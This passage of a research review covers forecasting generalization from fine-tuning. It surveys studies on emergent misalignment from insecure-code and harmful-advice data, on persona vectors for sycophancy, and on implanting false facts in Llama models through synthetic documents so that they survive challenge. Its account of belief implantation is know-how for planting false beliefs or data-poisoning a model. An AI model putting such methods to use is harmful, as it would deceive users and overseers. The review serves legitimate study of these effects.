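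The forecast was tested on new questions but not on new fine-tuning runs. The hidden state of a test question before fine-tuning does not depend on the training data, so a single regression would forecast the same result for every data set, but the results differed. With a separate regression for each data set, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct's hidden states, averaged over each question, explained 52 percent of the variance after training on financial advice and 22 percent after training on insecure code.

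The regression may also have learned something simpler than how fine-tuning spreads. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) had an LLM rate how much room each prompt leaves for a coherent but harmful answer. A question about a risky investment, for example, leaves much more room than a request to summarise a passage of mathematics. Although the LLM saw only the prompts, fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to those it rated higher. Hidden states very likely encode this difference between prompts, so a fair test of Zhang and colleagues' method would compare it with these ratings as well as with the average score.

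Forecasts that use the training data can distinguish between data sets. The distance between training and test prompts, which *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* used, is one example. Another comes from Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and their colleagues, who in 2025 introduced persona vectors, directions in the hidden states that stand for traits such as sycophancy. They make each vector by averaging differences, as in steering, and then calculate

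projection difference = average of (h_train − h_own) · v

Here v is the persona vector, scaled to length 1. For each training prompt, h_train is the average hidden state over the answer in the training data, and h_own is the average over the answer the unmodified model would give. A large value means the data would push the model towards the trait. Chen, Arditi and their colleagues report that data sets with larger values produced larger shifts in the trait after fine-tuning.

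A trainer could use projection difference to find training examples that would accidentally make a model more sycophantic. But it can't be used to predict which of two rules a model will learn. For example, cautious answers to medical questions have the same projection difference on a caution vector whichever rule the model learns.

Askin and colleagues found that the spread of misbehavior depends more on the kind of request than on its subject. They made 12 data sets, each with 4,100 training prompts, from three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four kinds of request (advice, tutoring, critique and summary). After training on harmful answers in one data set, models from three families tended to misbehave most on the same kind of request, even when the subject changed. For a trainer teaching B from medical advice, "be cautious when giving advice" may therefore be a stronger rival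 to B than A is.

### What pretraining exposure does to the spread

The studies above measure existing models, so they can't show whether familiarity with a behaviour causes it to spread. Askin and colleagues tested this by controlling the pretraining. They trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 on artificial text in which every task has two coherent answers. In one task, for example, the answer could be either the last or the first step of a sequence. They first fine-tuned each model to give one answer everywhere, then to give the other answer for one task in one domain. They measured spread as how much more often the model gave that other answer in the remaining domains.

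The share of pretraining examples with the other answer ranged from 32.5 to 100 percent. On the hardest task, increasing the share across this range raised the spread from about 7 to 15 percent. The behaviour also became more common in the fine-tuning domain, but the spread still grew as a proportion of the rate there, from 20 to 37 percent. On the easiest task, the spread stayed between 15 and 18 percent.

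A behaviour that is more familiar from pretraining can spread further during fine-tuning. This raises fidelity when the trainer wants the behaviour in every domain, as in A, but lowers it when the trainer wants it in only one domain, as in B. A measure that scores only the behaviour would rise in both cases, so a trainer teaching B would wrongly expect higher fidelity.

Across six tasks, the behaviour also spread further across domains when the model had been more accurate on the task before the final fine-tuning. The relationship was weaker when Askin and colleagues controlled for how well the fine-tuning had worked in its own domain. Because there were only six tasks and none were held out, the pattern needs testing on other models before it can be relied on for prediction.

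### Improbable text and spillover

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, ran a much larger test of a measurement taken before training. They had an LLM write 1,320 short texts, each ending in one of 12 keywords, such as "vermilion", "haggis" or "electrician". Some texts were true, some false and some close to nonsense. They trained a separate copy of the model for each text, inserting the text into 20 to 40 consecutive batches of ordinary training data.

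They then checked whether the keyword turned up where it didn't belong. One text stated that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model completed a sentence about the colour of polluted water with "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". To measure this effect, which they call priming, Sun and colleagues calculated

priming = average of P_after(keyword | prefix) / P_before(keyword | prefix)

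over many sentence openings on the same theme, such as colours. A value of 10 means that the keyword became ten times as probable on average.

The keyword's probability in its own text correlated with priming more consistently than the other seven measurements made before training. There was little priming when the model gave the keyword a probability above about one in a thousand, and below that, less probable keywords came with more priming. This held for each of the 12 keywords and in three families of models (PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama), during both instruction tuning and continued pretraining. Sun and colleagues report correlations and did not test whether a formula fitted to some texts could predict priming for the rest, but a chance result is unlikely because the pattern recurred across keywords and models.

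One possible explanation is that improbable text requires a larger change to the model. Raising a keyword's probability to one half takes about 20 bits from one in a million, compared with about 3 bits from one in ten. A larger change could more easily affect other sentences that end in a colour.

This result seems to conflict with Askin and colleagues' finding that familiar behaviours spread further, but only because the two studies measured different kinds of spread. In the artificial language, models applied a complete rule to new domains, where it still gave a coherent answer. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, a single word spread into sentences where it made little sense. With an unfamiliar target, a model may therefore generalise the rule poorly and still use the target's words and phrases in the wrong places, so a trainer should test for both.

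The training method also matters. Sun and colleagues cut priming by 50 to 95 percent by adding rewritten versions of the text or by discarding the largest weight updates, and the model still learned the text. A score calculated from only the target and the pretrained model can't account for the effect of such choices.

### How deeply an implanted belief takes hold

A fine-tuned model may give the answers it was trained to give until someone challenges them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied this by teaching 24 false facts, one at a time, to Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. For each fact, they generated 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, written as if the fact were true. They fine-tuned the model on these and 40,000 ordinary web pages. The web pages, and a marker at the start of each synthetic document, kept the model from bringing up the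 fact in unrelated conversations.

They sorted the facts into four classes by plausibility:

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |
| Events before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehoods | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
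| Egregious falsehoods | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

After fine-tuning, the models applied most of the facts to tasks that never mentioned them. One that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used the higher temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven. The models also kept most of the beliefs after a four-turn debate with another model, and when told to disregard the training and reason from first principles. Egregious facts were the main exception. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a passage that stated it.

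Slocum and colleagues taught six of the facts to Qwen3-32B and had it reason for up to 1,200 tokens before answering, with instructions to look for contradictions. The longer reasoning had almost no effect on the model's belief in those facts.

Plausibility also affected how the model represented the facts. In a separate experiment, Slocum and colleagues taught 20 false and 20 true facts to Llama 3.1 8B. They added 20 facts that they hadn't taught, trained linear probes to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 topics, and tested them on the one left out. The probes classified most of the implanted falsehoods as false. They classified as true every falsehood about events after the training data ends, and three of the five about earlier events. The probes may have relied on words that express surprise, which were unusually common in the synthetic documents, so detecting a falsehood doesn't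 necessarily mean that the model disbelieves it.

These results suggest that plausibility before training predicts how deeply a belief takes hold, but they don't provide a reliable way to forecast this for a new fact. Slocum and colleagues sorted the facts using rules of thumb that roughly track how hard a fact is to implant, so part of the relationship is built into the classes. A trainer with a new fact would have to classify it using their own judgment. The probability the unmodified model assigns to a statement of the fact would be a more objective score, and researchers could test it on facts outside the original 24.

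Prompting underestimated how well facts would withstand challenge after fine-tuning. Slocum and colleagues also tried 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact and kept the most effective one. The prompted model used most facts in its tasks, as the fine-tuned model did, but often gave them up when challenged.

These challenges all took place in conversation and did not change the weights, so they test robustness but not persistence, which is fidelity after further training. Askin and colleagues came closer to testing persistence by taking models that had learned harmful behaviour from one kind of request and training them on good answers to another. Misbehaviour usually fell to almost zero, whichever kind of request had caused it. The kind of request predicted where the behaviour spread but hardly affected how easily training removed it. However, this training directly opposed the behaviour,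 and differences in persistence might appear under neutral training.

### A proxy that ranks two models the wrong way round

Some measures of a pretrained model do not depend on the target. One is epiplexity, a recently proposed measure of how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from its training data. Its proponents use estimates of epiplexity to explain why some pretraining data lead to better results on new tasks. *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* (Li, 2026) presents a case in which such an estimate gives the wrong ranking.

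Li made two artificial data sets of 64-token sequences. Each sequence has a long background followed by six tokens that can reveal a label. The "background" data set has highly regular backgrounds, but the last six tokens reveal the label in only 10 percent of sequences. In the "label" data set, the backgrounds are less regular, and the last six tokens reveal the label in 95 percent. Li trained a small transformer on each data set and used the model's best validation loss to estimate learned structure. Li then tested whether a probe on the frozen model could predict the label in sequences whose backgrounds looked different.

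The estimate favoured the background data set with all three random seeds. With two of the seeds, the probe was 25 and 47 percentage points more accurate on the label data set. With the third, its accuracies on the two data sets were within a point of each other. When Li made the last tokens equally informative in both data sets, the estimate still favoured the regular backgrounds by as much as before, but the average difference in accuracy shrank to 0.6 points.

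One reversal refutes the claim that such an estimate always ranks data sets correctly, but the example is easy to construct. The probe also learned from the same sequences as the model. About 47,500 of the 50,000 training sequences in the label data set were informative, compared with 5,000 in the background data set, so some of the gap may come from the probe's training and not from the model's features. Li also did not fine-tune the models.

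Trainers need a score that refers to the target, and specifically to what distinguishes it from competing targets.

### When an easily read rival loses

Lovering and colleagues found that models tend to adopt a rival when it is easy to extract before fine-tuning. However, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found that models that had given up a rival contained more information about it.

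They fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another, a task in which models tend to use the words the sentences share as a shortcut. They tried to prevent this with several debiasing methods, most of which train a weak model to exploit the shortcut and then give less weight to examples the weak model gets right. They then measured how easily a linear probe could read the shortcut from each fine-tuned model. Their score is compression, the length of the uncompressed labels divided by the length of Voita and Titov's online code, so a higher number means the shortcut is easier to read.

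For one shortcut, whether the words of the second sentence appear in order within the first, the results on MultiNLI, one of two inference data sets, include:

| Model | Compression | Accuracy where the shortcut misleads |
|---|---|---|
| BERT before fine-tuning | 1.9 | not tested |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 6.5 percent |
| Least successful debiasing method | 3.9 | 13.2 percent |
| Most successful debiasing method | 4.7 | 57.6 percent |

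The shortcut was easiest to read from the model that relied on it least. Compression rose with robustness in six of seven combinations of data set and shortcut, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.76. Each correlation comes from only six to eight models, and none would be statistically significant on its own. Mendelson and Belinkov found better evidence when they varied the strength of one debiasing method in four steps, and the shortcut became easier to read as the debiasing grew stronger.

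A model may need to detect a misleading cue to discount it. Similarly, a model that has learned B can use drug names as good evidence that a question is medical, even though "be cautious when the question names a drug" is a rival to B. So an experimenter who probes the finished model and finds drug names easy to decode can't conclude that it has learned the rival. Only the model's answers to medical questions that name no drug can show whether it has.

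Mendelson and Belinkov probed the models after fine-tuning, so their result doesn't contradict Lovering and colleagues' forecast, which uses extractability before fine-tuning, but it does show a limit on any such forecast. Every model in the table started from the same BERT, so a score for the target and its rival in the pretrained model would have been identical for all of them. Yet their accuracy on examples where the shortcut misleads ranged from 6.5 to 57.6 percent. Such a score could at best rank targets for one training method, and a trainer who changes the method would have to check the ranking again.

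### How far the forecasts were tested

The forecasts differ in what they held out, and so in what a trainer can use them for:

| Measured before fine-tuning | Outcome | Cases | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three probe accuracies | Accuracy on the training task | 25 models from 5 families | Held-out models, but with probes chosen using all 25 |
| Hidden state of the test question | Harmlessness of the answers | 320 or 1,414 questions per model | Held-out questions, with a new fit for each run |
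| Distance between training and test prompts | Rate of harmful answers | 822 prompts, 12 combinations of model and data | Correlation, at the best layer |
| Distance between training and default system prompts | Narrowness | 120 fine-tuned models | Correlation |
| Relative extractability | Share of counterexamples needed | 20 pairs of target and rival | Correlation |
| Probability of the keyword | Priming | 1,320 texts | Correlation, repeated in three families |

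A correlation can be at least as good evidence as a cross-validated regression. Nobody fitted relative extractability to the outcomes, so it can't overfit them as a regression can. But a correlation only lets the trainer rank targets. To forecast that B needs, say, 5 percent counterexamples, someone would have to fit a curve to past targets and test it on new ones.

A promising result can fail that stricter test. David and colleagues' summary of gradients, described earlier, ranked data sets well on one model but failed when they fixed the formula and applied it to new measurements. The forecasts in the table have not been tested as strictly on new models and new targets together.

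None of these studies applies several of the candidate measures, such as codelength, in-context learnability and steering efficacy, to the same targets and then scores fidelity. Sun and colleagues came closest. They took eight measurements on the same 1,320 texts and used spillover as the outcome, but they measured the text itself and the probabilities the model assigned to it, and their targets were single facts. Lovering and colleagues compared codelength and the area under a loss curve on the same 20 pairs, but these two measures are nearly the same quantity.
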